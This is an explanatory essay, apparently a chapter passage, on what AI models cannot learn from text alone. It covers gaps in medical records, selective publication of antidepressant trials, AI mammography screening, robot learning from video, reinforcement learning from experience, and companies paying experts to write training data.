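Collins and Thorne say that models match PhD students at reviewing the literature but not at original thought, and that they fail on new kinds of questions. As a general claim, this doesn't fit the mathematics of 2026. No text contained the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances. In July an AI model, Fable, helped find a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. Anyone with the right training can verify the counterexample with a brief calculation, according to Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*.

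Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to what they call *hypernormal* science, where researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving set problems. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but the Erdős result went against their consensus.

These successes are weaker evidence about the kind of judgement Collins studied. The physicists relied on the author's reputation because they didn't have time to check his argument. When a quick calculation can settle a claim, nobody needs to know who the author is or where the paper appeared, but few claims about gravitational-wave detectors are so easy to check.

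Mathematicians also can't learn from a quick check which questions to pursue next. Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions often lead to fewer talks, seminars and collaborations than solutions normally do. The people who prompted the model often can't answer questions about the result, and fewer newcomers join the field. If Collins and Thorne are right about where judgement forms, mathematicians will have fewer chances to develop it, and future models will have less conversation to learn from, even if someone records it.

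## Clinical practice and the records medicine keeps

Hospitals write down far more of their work than mathematicians do. Doctors need notes for the patient's next visit, and insurers want to know what they are paying for. But people keep each record for a purpose and leave out whatever doesn't serve it.

### One visit, five filters

Suppose a 60-year-old woman sees her doctor because she is tired. The doctor notices that she is out of breath after crossing the room, but not that her wedding ring has become loose, so nobody will write that down. Doctors may also respond to something they can't name, like the physician who diagnosed syphilis from a tremor he didn't know he was seeing. Such impressions appear in the record only through what the doctor does next, such as ordering a chest X-ray that tiredness alone would not justify.

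A woman takes only half her heart tablets to save money and doesn't mention it. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why records have gaps. In earlier interviews, people described patients who did not disclose sensitive conditions, and language and cultural barriers, particularly in emergency care. In the woman's case, the pharmacy's refill dates still provide evidence of what she left out, because a month's supply of tablets now lasts two months.

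The doctor then types a few lines of notes. According to Gurupur and colleagues, tired staff and confusing software both lead to empty fields, and hospitals in Belgium often failed to record even height and weight consistently. If the doctor skips the patient's weight, the chart won't show how much she has lost. Sometimes a reader can infer the weight from another entry, such as the dose of a drug that doctors adjust for weight.

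Notes also replace the patient's words with a clinician's. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice and in two voices closer to how patients talk. In one case, the clinical version read "no hallucinations", while the patient's version read "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Of the 11 models tested, 8 chose the correct type of dementia when given the clinical version, but 8 chose a type known for causing hallucinations when given the patient's version.

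Across 12 models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, the error rate rose from 36.5% on accounts in a clinical voice to 46.2% on accounts in patients' voices, and the rise was not detectably smaller for larger models. When a model first rewrote the patient's account as clinical notes, the gap halved, but the rewriting also added invented details. One explanation for the gap is that models have read a lot of clinicians' prose and few patients' own accounts. The patients' versions were also longer and were generated with different settings, so voice may not explain the whole gap.

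Next, someone turns the notes into billing codes. The woman's visit may become a single code for fatigue, which leaves out her breathlessness. Money also affects which codes get recorded. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors can treat it with expensive albumin or with cheaper fluids called crystalloids. Patients given albumin are more likely to have a sepsis code, while among those given crystalloids, only the most severe cases have one.

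In an invented example of this effect, each fluid goes to 100 patients, 40 of them severely ill. With either fluid, 16 of the severely ill and 3 of the others die. If the hospital codes all 100 albumin patients but only the 40 severe cases in the other group, a researcher who searches by code will find death rates of 19% and 40%, although the fluids worked equally well. The charts may contain enough to correct this, since they list treatments and test results even for patients without the code. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues found in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011) that mistakes in a minority of pneumonia cases substantially changed the estimated death rate.

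Few visits contribute to a published study, and researchers often choose patients whose records look complete. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) examine the biases this creates in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*. These biases arise partly because sick people have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those with severe disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A published average may therefore describe people much sicker than the woman who came in tired. Papers usually state whom they included, so a reader can tell that patients like her are missing, but not what happened to them.

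### What the order for a test reveals

A medical record contains a laboratory result only if someone ordered the test, often because they were worried about the patient. The order itself is therefore a clue to the patient's health, whatever the result.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong this clue is. Using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year, they examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 tests (86%), the presence of an order, whatever the result, was significantly associated with survival. Among the 174 tests for which they could compare timing with results, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result in 118 (68%).

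The timing of a blood test is informative because hospitals have routines. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that staff usually take blood early in the morning so that the results are ready when doctors visit patients three or four hours later. A sample taken in the middle of the night suggests that something alarming happened. A normal result at 3 a.m. can therefore be a worse sign than a slightly abnormal one from the morning round.

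Like the rheumatoid-factor results, these values are usually not missing at random, so an average of the recorded ones makes patients look sicker than they are. Treating each blank as information can recover part of the doctor's opinion, which the notes may not mention. A test order shows that the doctor was worried, but it doesn't always show why.

Routines can also create patterns that don't come from the body. The same review describes hospital data in which the blood sugar of critically ill patients seemed to rise and fall over the day. Part of the cause was that staff took more samples from sicker patients, though researchers first attributed the pattern to the body's internal clock.

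The point at which a patient's record stops can also be informative. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared the records of people with advanced lung cancer with a more complete source of death dates. Among patients whose deaths the records had missed, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. A model could learn that a record ending after a serious diagnosis often means death, but records also end when patients move to another hospital, and only the outside source could show which had happened. Using the records alone overestimated typical survival by about half a month in one group of patients. In a simulation where the records contained only 63% of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months.

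### When ordering habits change

A model that learns from test orders learns how doctors decide to order them. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test, which helps to detect sepsis, only when they are worried. Sepsis is present in 30% of the tested patients and 1% of the rest. A model could predict sepsis fairly well there just by checking whether a doctor ordered the test. A second hospital tests everyone on admission. The same model would put every patient's risk there at 30%, even though nothing about the disease has changed. Its warnings would be useless, and training it on another ten years of records from the first hospital would not help.

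In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) trained each model on intensive-care records with and without information about which measurements staff took, to test how much that information helped. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Prediction | Tested on | With information on what staff measured | Without it |
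|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Same hospital system | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| Short or long stay | Same hospital system | 0.814 | 0.737 |
| Sepsis at any time, judged from the whole stay | Another hospital system | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| Sepsis, predicted hour by hour | Another hospital system | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The information helped most in predicting length of stay, which depends partly on how the hospital works. It also helped identify sepsis at another hospital system, so the two systems share some ordering habits. But a record of the whole stay includes the tests that doctors ordered after they began to suspect sepsis, so the model's predictions could partly reflect that suspicion. A bedside warning has to come before then. In the hourly test, the information led to earlier detection but more false alarms, and the overall score was slightly lower.

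That difference is small enough to be chance. The researchers also point to a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which models did much worse at a hospital whose data the competitors had never seen. Performance dropped more for models that used more elaborate information about missing values than for those that used simple indicators or none. This is what one would expect if the models had learned local habits, though the competition wasn't designed to isolate that cause.

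Records from many hospitals would help a model separate the habits from the disease, if the habits differ and the records identify the hospital. Even then, using the model might change the habits it relies on. If doctors stop testing patients it rates as low risk, a missing test will no longer mean what it meant in the training data.

### Filling the gaps in 1,000 records

Other parts of a patient's record sometimes contain enough information to fill in a missing value. Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, wanted to calculate an index of how much stress had worn down patients' bodies. The index combines ten measures, including blood pressure, cholesterol and C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation. The records of 1,000 patients in North Carolina lacked 4,009 of the 10,000 values.

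The team used diagnoses to infer what missing measurements would have shown. If a patient has a diabetes diagnosis but no blood-sugar result, the missing result would probably have been unhealthy. Trained reviewers had already spent about 100 hours checking the charts of 100 patients, using a short list of relevant diagnoses from clinicians. The team wrote a program to search the diagnosis codes, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to suggest more search terms.

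| Method | Gaps filled, out of 413 |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reading charts | 45 |
| Program with the clinicians' terms | 51 |
| Program with Gemini's terms, given only the measures | 89 |
| Program with Gemini's terms, given the clinicians' examples | 83 |
| The same, after clinicians removed unsuitable diagnoses | 73 |

Gemini received no patient data. It supplied general knowledge about which diagnoses go with which abnormal measurements, while the facts about each patient came from the codes. A bigger model might suggest better terms, but it could not find a diagnosis that nobody had entered. In the full sample, the program using the clinician-approved terms filled 789 of the 4,009 gaps, or about 20%.

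The larger numbers don't necessarily mean better recovery. Much of the disagreement between the program and the reviewers concerned C-reactive protein, because the program could count an infection that the reviewers considered irrelevant, such as one in the urinary tract. Nobody had blood samples to check whether the program or the reviewers were right.

The method can also fill a gap only with "unhealthy", since healthy people don't receive a diagnosis of normal cholesterol. Only 45 of the 1,000 patients had a C-reactive protein result, and the program added 581 unhealthy ones. At least 93% of the results would then be unhealthy, leaving out the 374 patients who still had no value. After the program ran, the median index for the whole sample rose from 0.33 to 0.40. Some of that increase may reflect illness missing from the records, and some may occur because the method can add only unhealthy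 values.

### The antidepressant trials that journals left out

Publication is the filter whose effect is easiest to measure, because another institution sometimes keeps a full list of trials. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, favourable or not, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what had appeared in journals.

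| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The published results also overstated the drugs' effect by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing results or journals had rejected them.

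Reading more journals would not have corrected the bias, because every article had passed through the same filter. Statisticians look for signs of unpublished trials by plotting each trial's result against its size. The results of small trials vary more by chance, but they should scatter evenly around those of large trials, so a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some trials are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no sign of such a gap in the plots for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 trials were missing.

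Selective reporting in published articles can hide as much as leaving trials unpublished. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Articles presented ten negative trials as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or changing which outcome counted as the main one. The paper concludes that nobody could have discovered this without the FDA's reviews.

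Those reviews are also text, so correcting this omission didn't require a camera or a sensor. They are a form of elicited data, because the law required companies to hand over results they might otherwise have withheld. In 2005, journals also began requiring companies to register trials, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), an update with the same main title, looked at 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals with results that matched the FDA's, and so did 7 of the 15 negative ones, a much larger share than before. Journals exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, half the earlier 0.10. Because the update covered only four drugs, it is hard to attribute the improvement to the new rules.

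A language model trained on journals alone would have learned the 94% figure. A model trained today can also read the 2008 comparison, so it can give the right answer about those 12 drugs. It could also discount every published result by the average exaggeration, but this would be wrong for many drugs because the exaggeration varied so much between them. The model would have little to guide it on a drug whose trials nobody has checked against a regulator's files.

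### Textbooks, patients and private shorthand

If medical records contain information that textbooks leave out, training on records should teach a model things that more textbooks would not. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The researchers trained copies of each on the same number of tokens, using either textbook-style material about medicine in general or material about particular patients. Much of the patient material came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The researchers hid whatever staff would not yet have known at each stage of care, so that the model had to decide with incomplete information.

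The table shows accuracy on two tasks, predicting where patients would go when they left hospital and identifying their main diagnosis.

| Version of the model | Destination, Qwen | Diagnosis, Qwen | Destination, Llama | Diagnosis, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 15% | 72% | 16% | 56% |
| Textbook-style data | 26% | 76% | 31% | 55% |
| Patient-based data | 52% | 83% | 57% | 72% |
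| Developer's own chat version | 43% | 75% | 44% | 62% |

The larger gain on destination makes sense because textbooks describe diseases, but whether someone goes home or to a nursing facility also depends on family, insurance and local practice. The models lost little factual knowledge through patient-based training, since both versions of Qwen scored about 77% on a general test of medical facts. A small share of patient data was often enough. When it made up a quarter of the training material, Qwen scored 53% on destination and 83% on diagnosis.

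However, part of the gain may come from familiarity, because the test also came from MIMIC-III. The patient-based models had trained on records in the same format from the same hospital, and the textbook models had not. The developer's chat version of Qwen, which had none of this special training, beat the textbook version by 17 points on destination, which suggests that the task's format caused some of the textbook version's errors. On exam questions about patients from two collections that neither version had trained on, the patient-based models scored between 1.6 points lower and 3 points higher than the textbook models. All the scores in the table are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test cases per task. If so, chance could explain Qwen's 7-point difference on diagnosis, but not its 26-point difference on destination.

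*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about format. It tested 95 models, now mostly outdated, on 87 tasks based on real clinical text. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 models, and took Gemini 1.5 Pro from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100. A model can learn very little medicine from five random examples, so the scores without examples must have understated the knowledge the models already had.

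Privacy keeps most hospital notes out of the text that general models learn from, and the notes contain shorthand that doctors seldom use elsewhere. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) counted how often such abbreviations appear in public training collections. "AVSS", meaning a patient has no fever and stable vital signs, occurs 10,766 times in one set of hospital notes. They estimated that only 12 documents use it in this sense in Dolma, a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. "GBM", for the brain cancer glioblastoma, occurs 1,824 times in the notes but in about 204,000 Dolma documents.

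Models were more accurate on abbreviations that appeared more often in their training text, but larger models did better on the rare ones. In a test of 100 abbreviations, versions of LLaMA trained on the same collection of text scored 54% with 7 billion parameters and 71% with 65 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 96%, though its training text is not public.

Shorthand is an easy gap to close with more data. An abbreviation usually has the same meaning throughout a hospital, so a model may need only a few documents that explain it, and a larger crawl is likely to contain more of them. But a model can't learn from these documents how often patients have stable vital signs. A larger crawl also brings in more errors. Jia and colleagues found that a noticeable share of documents on disputed medical claims supported those claims, and that models could repeat them.

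### Reading the mammogram instead of the report

When a radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, the report may be only a line or two. It won't describe a faint shadow that the radiologist overlooked or considered harmless. A model trained on millions of these reports could learn what radiologists notice and think worth writing down, but not what they miss. The image still contains the shadow, and the patient's later history may show whether it was cancer. A program that learns from images paired with confirmed diagnoses can therefore pick up signs that no report mentions.

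*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first estimated the risk of cancer from the image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how one radiologist then read low- or intermediate-risk images and two read high-risk ones, with the program's findings to help them.

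| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI detected more cancers without causing more false alarms, and it took less of the radiologists' time. The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more.

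The trial shows that a program trained on images could add something to what experts saw in the same images. It doesn't compare images with written reports, because radiologists in both groups had the images. The program also changed how many people read each image, and the trial can't separate the effect of the program's findings from the effect of focusing radiologists' attention on high-risk cases.

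Older screening data shows more clearly what the AI contributes. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* ran an AI system on 249,402 mammograms from Denmark and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. The researchers set the system to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did. It flagged 1,292 and the radiologists flagged 1,291, but some of the cancers were different. The system flagged 126 that were diagnosed only after screening had cleared the woman, compared with 39 for the radiologists, and it missed more of the cancers that screening had caught.

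The comparison is less even than it looks, because a cancer counts as missed only if the radiologists' final decision was to clear it. This makes the radiologists look worse on those cancers and better on the rest. Still, the system rated something as suspicious in at least 126 of the images that radiologists had cleared. Radiologists and the system together could find more cancers than either alone, which fits the Swedish result.

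A high AI score on a mammogram doesn't establish that a woman has cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI gave its top score to the earlier mammograms of 40% of women with interval cancers, which appear between screenings, but also to about 9% of mammograms from women without cancer. Some tumours also grow after the screening, so the earlier mammogram shows no sign of them. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) asked two radiologists to re-examine the earlier images of 429 women with interval cancers. One of the categories was for images that had been correctly read as normal.

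Diagnoses are also filtered. If the radiologists and the program both miss a slow-growing cancer, and it causes no symptoms before the next screening, the woman is counted as healthy in the figures. A program trained on the same records would learn that her mammogram was normal.

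## What recordings, sensors and direct experience add

A program that reads mammograms can find cancers that no report mentions. But other kinds of missing information require other kinds of data, and each source has its own gaps.

| What text leaves out | What could supply it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Details people could give but don't, such as head counts | Asking people directly | Whatever they haven't noticed, can't put into words or won't reveal |
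| Habits and judgements that experts can't explain | Records of what experts do and what they were responding to | Their reasons, and the results of choices they didn't make |
| How things look and move | Images and video | Weight, force, smell and anything out of shot |
| How hard to grip or push | Touch and force sensors | Sensations the sensors can't detect, and the purpose of the movement |
| What happens when someone tries something new | A model's own trials, with feedback | Results that take years, are too dangerous to test or can't be scored |

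Earlier experiments support asking questions and using records. Caption writers mentioned far more absent objects when researchers asked them to, and GPT-4o learned something from tutors' replies that interviews with tutors had missed. Different evidence supports using video and direct experience.

### Does a child see more data than a language model?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument for video compares the bytes that reach a child's brain with the bytes in a training text. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, gives this arithmetic:

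- **Text:** 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes
- **A four-year-old:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic-nerve fibres × 1 byte per second = about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes

He concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model.

Two years earlier, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) gave the child a much larger lead, estimating that it had taken in 50 times as much data as a language model. He has since cut his estimate of the data each nerve fibre carries from 10 bytes per second to one. His figure for text has grown 4.5-fold because models train on more tokens and he now counts three bytes per token instead of two.

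The result also depends on where in the visual system one measures the data rate. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's internal activity, gives rough rates for three points between the eye and the brain. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate that people need only about 10 bits per second for actions such as typing. The table multiplies each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours.

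| Where one counts | Bits per second | Bytes in four years | Compared with LeCun's figure for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 7 × 10^16 | 800 times as much |
| Signals leaving the retina | 10^6 | 7 × 10^12 | About a twelfth |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex | 10^4 | 7 × 10^10 | Less than a thousandth |
| Information used in behaviour | 10 | 7 × 10^7 | About a millionth |

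Much of what the eye discards is repetition, so the low figures don't prove that text is richer. But the comparison can't show which source has more to learn from when its results range from a millionth to 800 times.

Video is also highly redundant. By LeCun's count, a child who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes, as many bytes as 2.4 billion tokens of text. In a post reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), LeCun replies that *self-supervised* learning, in which a model learns to predict one part of the data from another, needs redundancy. Television static takes up as many bytes as a film but contains nothing to learn, because no part of it helps to predict any other. Films of falling cups repeat themselves because gravity acts on every cup, and a model can learn about gravity from the repetition. Once it has learned the rule, more films of falling cups add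 little.

Video contains details that no model could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains that a model trained to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's models instead predict a simplified description of the scene and ignore such details.

Another objection is that language is already compressed. It came up when LeCun made the comparison in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Which facts a source contains matters more than its size in bytes. "The stove is hot" takes 16 bytes. A child looking at the stove receives millions of bytes every second and may still not know that it's hot, because a hot stove often looks the same as a cold one. But a written warning doesn't give a robot the exact position of its fingers.

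The amount of video does not seem to be what matters most. LeCun reports in his slides that V-JEPA 2, a video model he worked on at Meta, trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. He also notes there that any 10-year-old can clear a dinner table without training and that robots come nowhere close. One difference is that children choose where to look and can pick things up to see what happens.

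Small amounts of well-chosen data can also add a lot. Scientific American reported that a simple model learned to match words to images from 61 hours of video and sound recorded from one child's point of view, a basic form of recognition that text alone can't provide. After training on a million hours of general video, V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot video to learn to pick up and place objects in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of its training data, according to the paper's abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

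### Learning from video of people at work

Robots provide a test of whether recordings contain skills that text leaves out. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, worn mostly during work or chores. Software estimated the position of the wearer's wrists and fingers, and the model learned to predict how they would move next. The team then fine-tuned the model on five robot tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations by a person controlling the robot.

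To measure the effect of scale, the team varied only the amount of human video. With 1,000 hours, the robot's average score was 0.30, where 1 means completing the task and partial success earns part of a point. With 20,000 hours, it was 0.71. The error in predicting people's hand movements closely followed a scaling law:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce an impossible negative error above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. In that case, the error falls from 0.024 to about 0.015 as the amount of video grows from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and each doubling removes about 0.002. The formula would reach zero at about three million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

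The type of information mattered as well as the amount. When the team trained the model on wrist movements without finger movements, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Even the full recordings didn't measure force. Video of a hand squashing a sponge gives some indication of how hard it is pressing, but a hand holding a glass jar looks much the same whether its grip is loose or tight.

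Four other projects tested different kinds of data. *Motus2* (2026) used up to 20,000 hours of similar video. Generalist, a robotics company, trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of recordings from devices people wore at work and at home. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) trained a walking robot entirely on computer-generated examples, and *RoboCasa365* (2026) varied the number of simulated kitchens in the training data. Each project used its own tasks, so the scores in the table aren't comparable across rows.

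| Project | Change in training data | Result | Test in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 → 20,000 hours of human video | Score of 0.30 → 0.71 | With extra training on matched human and robot data, 88% success at folding shirts and 55% at opening bottles after one robot demonstration of each task or bottle |
| *Motus2* | No first-person video → up to 20,000 hours → robot data added | 0% → 51% → 84% success | None in this comparison; the team fine-tuned the model on each task |
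| GEN-1 | No pretraining → GEN-0, an earlier model → GEN-1 | 19% → 64% → 99% success | Adapted to each task and robot with about an hour of robot data |
| *Perceptive Humanoid Motion* | 300 hours from 1,000 simulated homes | 91% on single tasks, 70% on sequences | Real places the robot had not seen, but only one for the sequences |
| *RoboCasa365* | 5 → 25 → 2,500 simulated kitchens | 53% → 57% → 62% success | Ten other simulated kitchens, after 50 demonstrations per task |

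The *EgoScale* comparison is the clearest evidence that more recordings help. GEN-1's result can't be credited to data alone, because Generalist also used more computing power and improved its methods. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of data for the earlier model, about half as much as GEN-1 had. GEN-1's 99% is the average of three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), and Generalist acknowledges that other tasks haven't reached that level.

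The variety of recordings can matter more than their total length. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which robots handled new situations better as they were trained on more kinds of places and objects, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. Another year of filming the same kitchen is closer to same-source data than a few hours of filming in each of a thousand other kitchens.

A recording can also teach a robot movements that nobody has described. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a later model succeeded 59% of the time on ten simple tasks after one demonstration of each, lasting 3 to 12 seconds. After brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. The company points out that it's much easier to show someone how to press two Lego bricks together than to explain it. Recordings can therefore give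 a machine some of the bodily skill that Collins called somatic, though pressing bricks together is far simpler than most skilled work.

It is hard to tell how new a task is to a robot model. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model from the US company Physical Intelligence that folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for experienced operators trying the task on that robot for the first time. The model also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person guided it step by step. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, so the model was adapting a related task to another robot and object rather than combining unrelated skills.

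### Learning from consequences

Video shows a model what people did and what happened next. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own actions. The method is reinforcement learning, which a robot could use to learn to open jars.

1. **Action.** The robot grips a lid and turns it.
2. **Consequence.** The lid comes off, or the robot's fingers slip.
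3. **Reward.** A rule turns the result into a number, such as 1 for an open jar and 0 for a closed one.
4. **Revision.** The training program makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely, and the robot tries again.

The second step adds new information, because whether the lid moves depends on the jar, not on what anyone wrote about jars. The robot can also try a grip that nobody has recorded. If people score its plans before it carries them out, training will favour the grips they expect to work, and the robot may never discover a better one that looks wrong to them. This is why Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of actions.

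Generalist says its robot model GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated its tasks. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took about 34. The company attributes the gain partly to learning from experience, and also to recordings of people doing other tasks quickly and a new way of running the model.

Experience can help with tasks an agent hasn't practised, though not reliably. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots and built up experience over three rounds. Its success rate on 16 complex kitchen tasks outside the practice set rose from 30% to 44%, but with 80 attempts per round, chance could account for some of the rise. A second model fell from 24% to 21% on the same tasks. It improved from 57% to 68% on unseen tasks in another simulator.

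According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, Sutton repeated the general argument in August 2026, saying that the next leap will come from agents that keep learning from the world they work in. How much they can learn that way depends on how quickly and clearly the world responds.

A model can often run its code and get a test result within a second. At one attempt per second, one computer could make 86,400 attempts a day. Games have complete rules and definite results, so AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself. In mathematics, a proof checker can show whether a proof is valid. The reward can still be wrong, because a program may pass every test and fail on a case the tests don't cover.

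Feedback on medical treatment is much slower. If the reward is whether patients are alive after five years, an agent can use complete results to revise its advice only twice in a decade. It also can't try random doses on people to see what happens. Doctors sometimes measure something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but a drug that shrinks tumours may not help patients live longer.

In policy and management, it is hard to tell which effects a decision caused. A government that raises interest rates sees what happens to inflation, but wages, exports and oil prices change at the same time. A manager who reorganises a department never sees how the same people would have done under the old arrangement. Trying the change in only some branches would help, but few organisations have enough similar branches, and people could lose their jobs if the change is a mistake. A larger model can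 analyse such results better, but it can't speed up results that take years to appear or rerun last year's economy with a different interest rate.

### What companies pay experts to write and grade

Developers pay experts to write tests for work that can't be checked automatically. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about these experts, explains that a computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to set out what good work looks like in their fields.

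The article follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost much of her work to AI and joined a project run by Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, then writing an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each question took several hours. A developer can use the answer as a demonstration and the list to score thousands of a model's own attempts.

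Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS based largely on the company's own figures. That is nearly $1.5 billion a year. About 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, averaging roughly eight hours each. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), an article on a recruitment company's blog, cites TIME magazine's estimate that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on data from people.

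| Work | Advertised hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Lawyers, highest rate | $400 |
| Physicists | $170 |
| Doctors, through Mercor | $110–250 |
| Law, medicine and finance, typical rate by platform | $24–300 |

The first two rates come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the range across platforms comes from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compared advertisements on 4 December 2026. Workers don't always receive the advertised pay. Katya's project stopped after two days and never restarted.

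This spending shows that developers don't expect another crawl of the web to supply everything they need. They rarely publish comparisons of models trained with and without the paid data, so it's hard to tell how much the data improves their models.

Grading criteria also filter out information, since they contain only what experts can put into words. The written criteria that Spangher and colleagues tested missed part of what a model could predict from people's past decisions. Silver and Sutton's objection applies too, because a lawyer who grades a contract is predicting how it would hold up in a dispute, and no court has tested that prediction.

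### What cameras and records leave out

Someone decides where to put a camera, when to turn it on and which recordings to keep. About 20% of the main *EgoScale* video shows retail and consumer goods and 12% shows fashion, while many other categories, including healthcare and education, have small shares. A robot trained on it would therefore get far more video of shops than of hospitals. People may also work more carefully when they know a camera is on, and leave out shortcuts they use every day.

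Head cameras record how people look for things, which people rarely write down. *ActiveScale* (2026) points out that people move their heads to search for objects or to see around something in the way, and the video captures those movements. But it doesn't show what the wearer noticed. If the doctor who diagnosed syphilis had worn a head camera, the video would have included his patients' faces, but nothing in it would have indicated that he was responding to their eyes.

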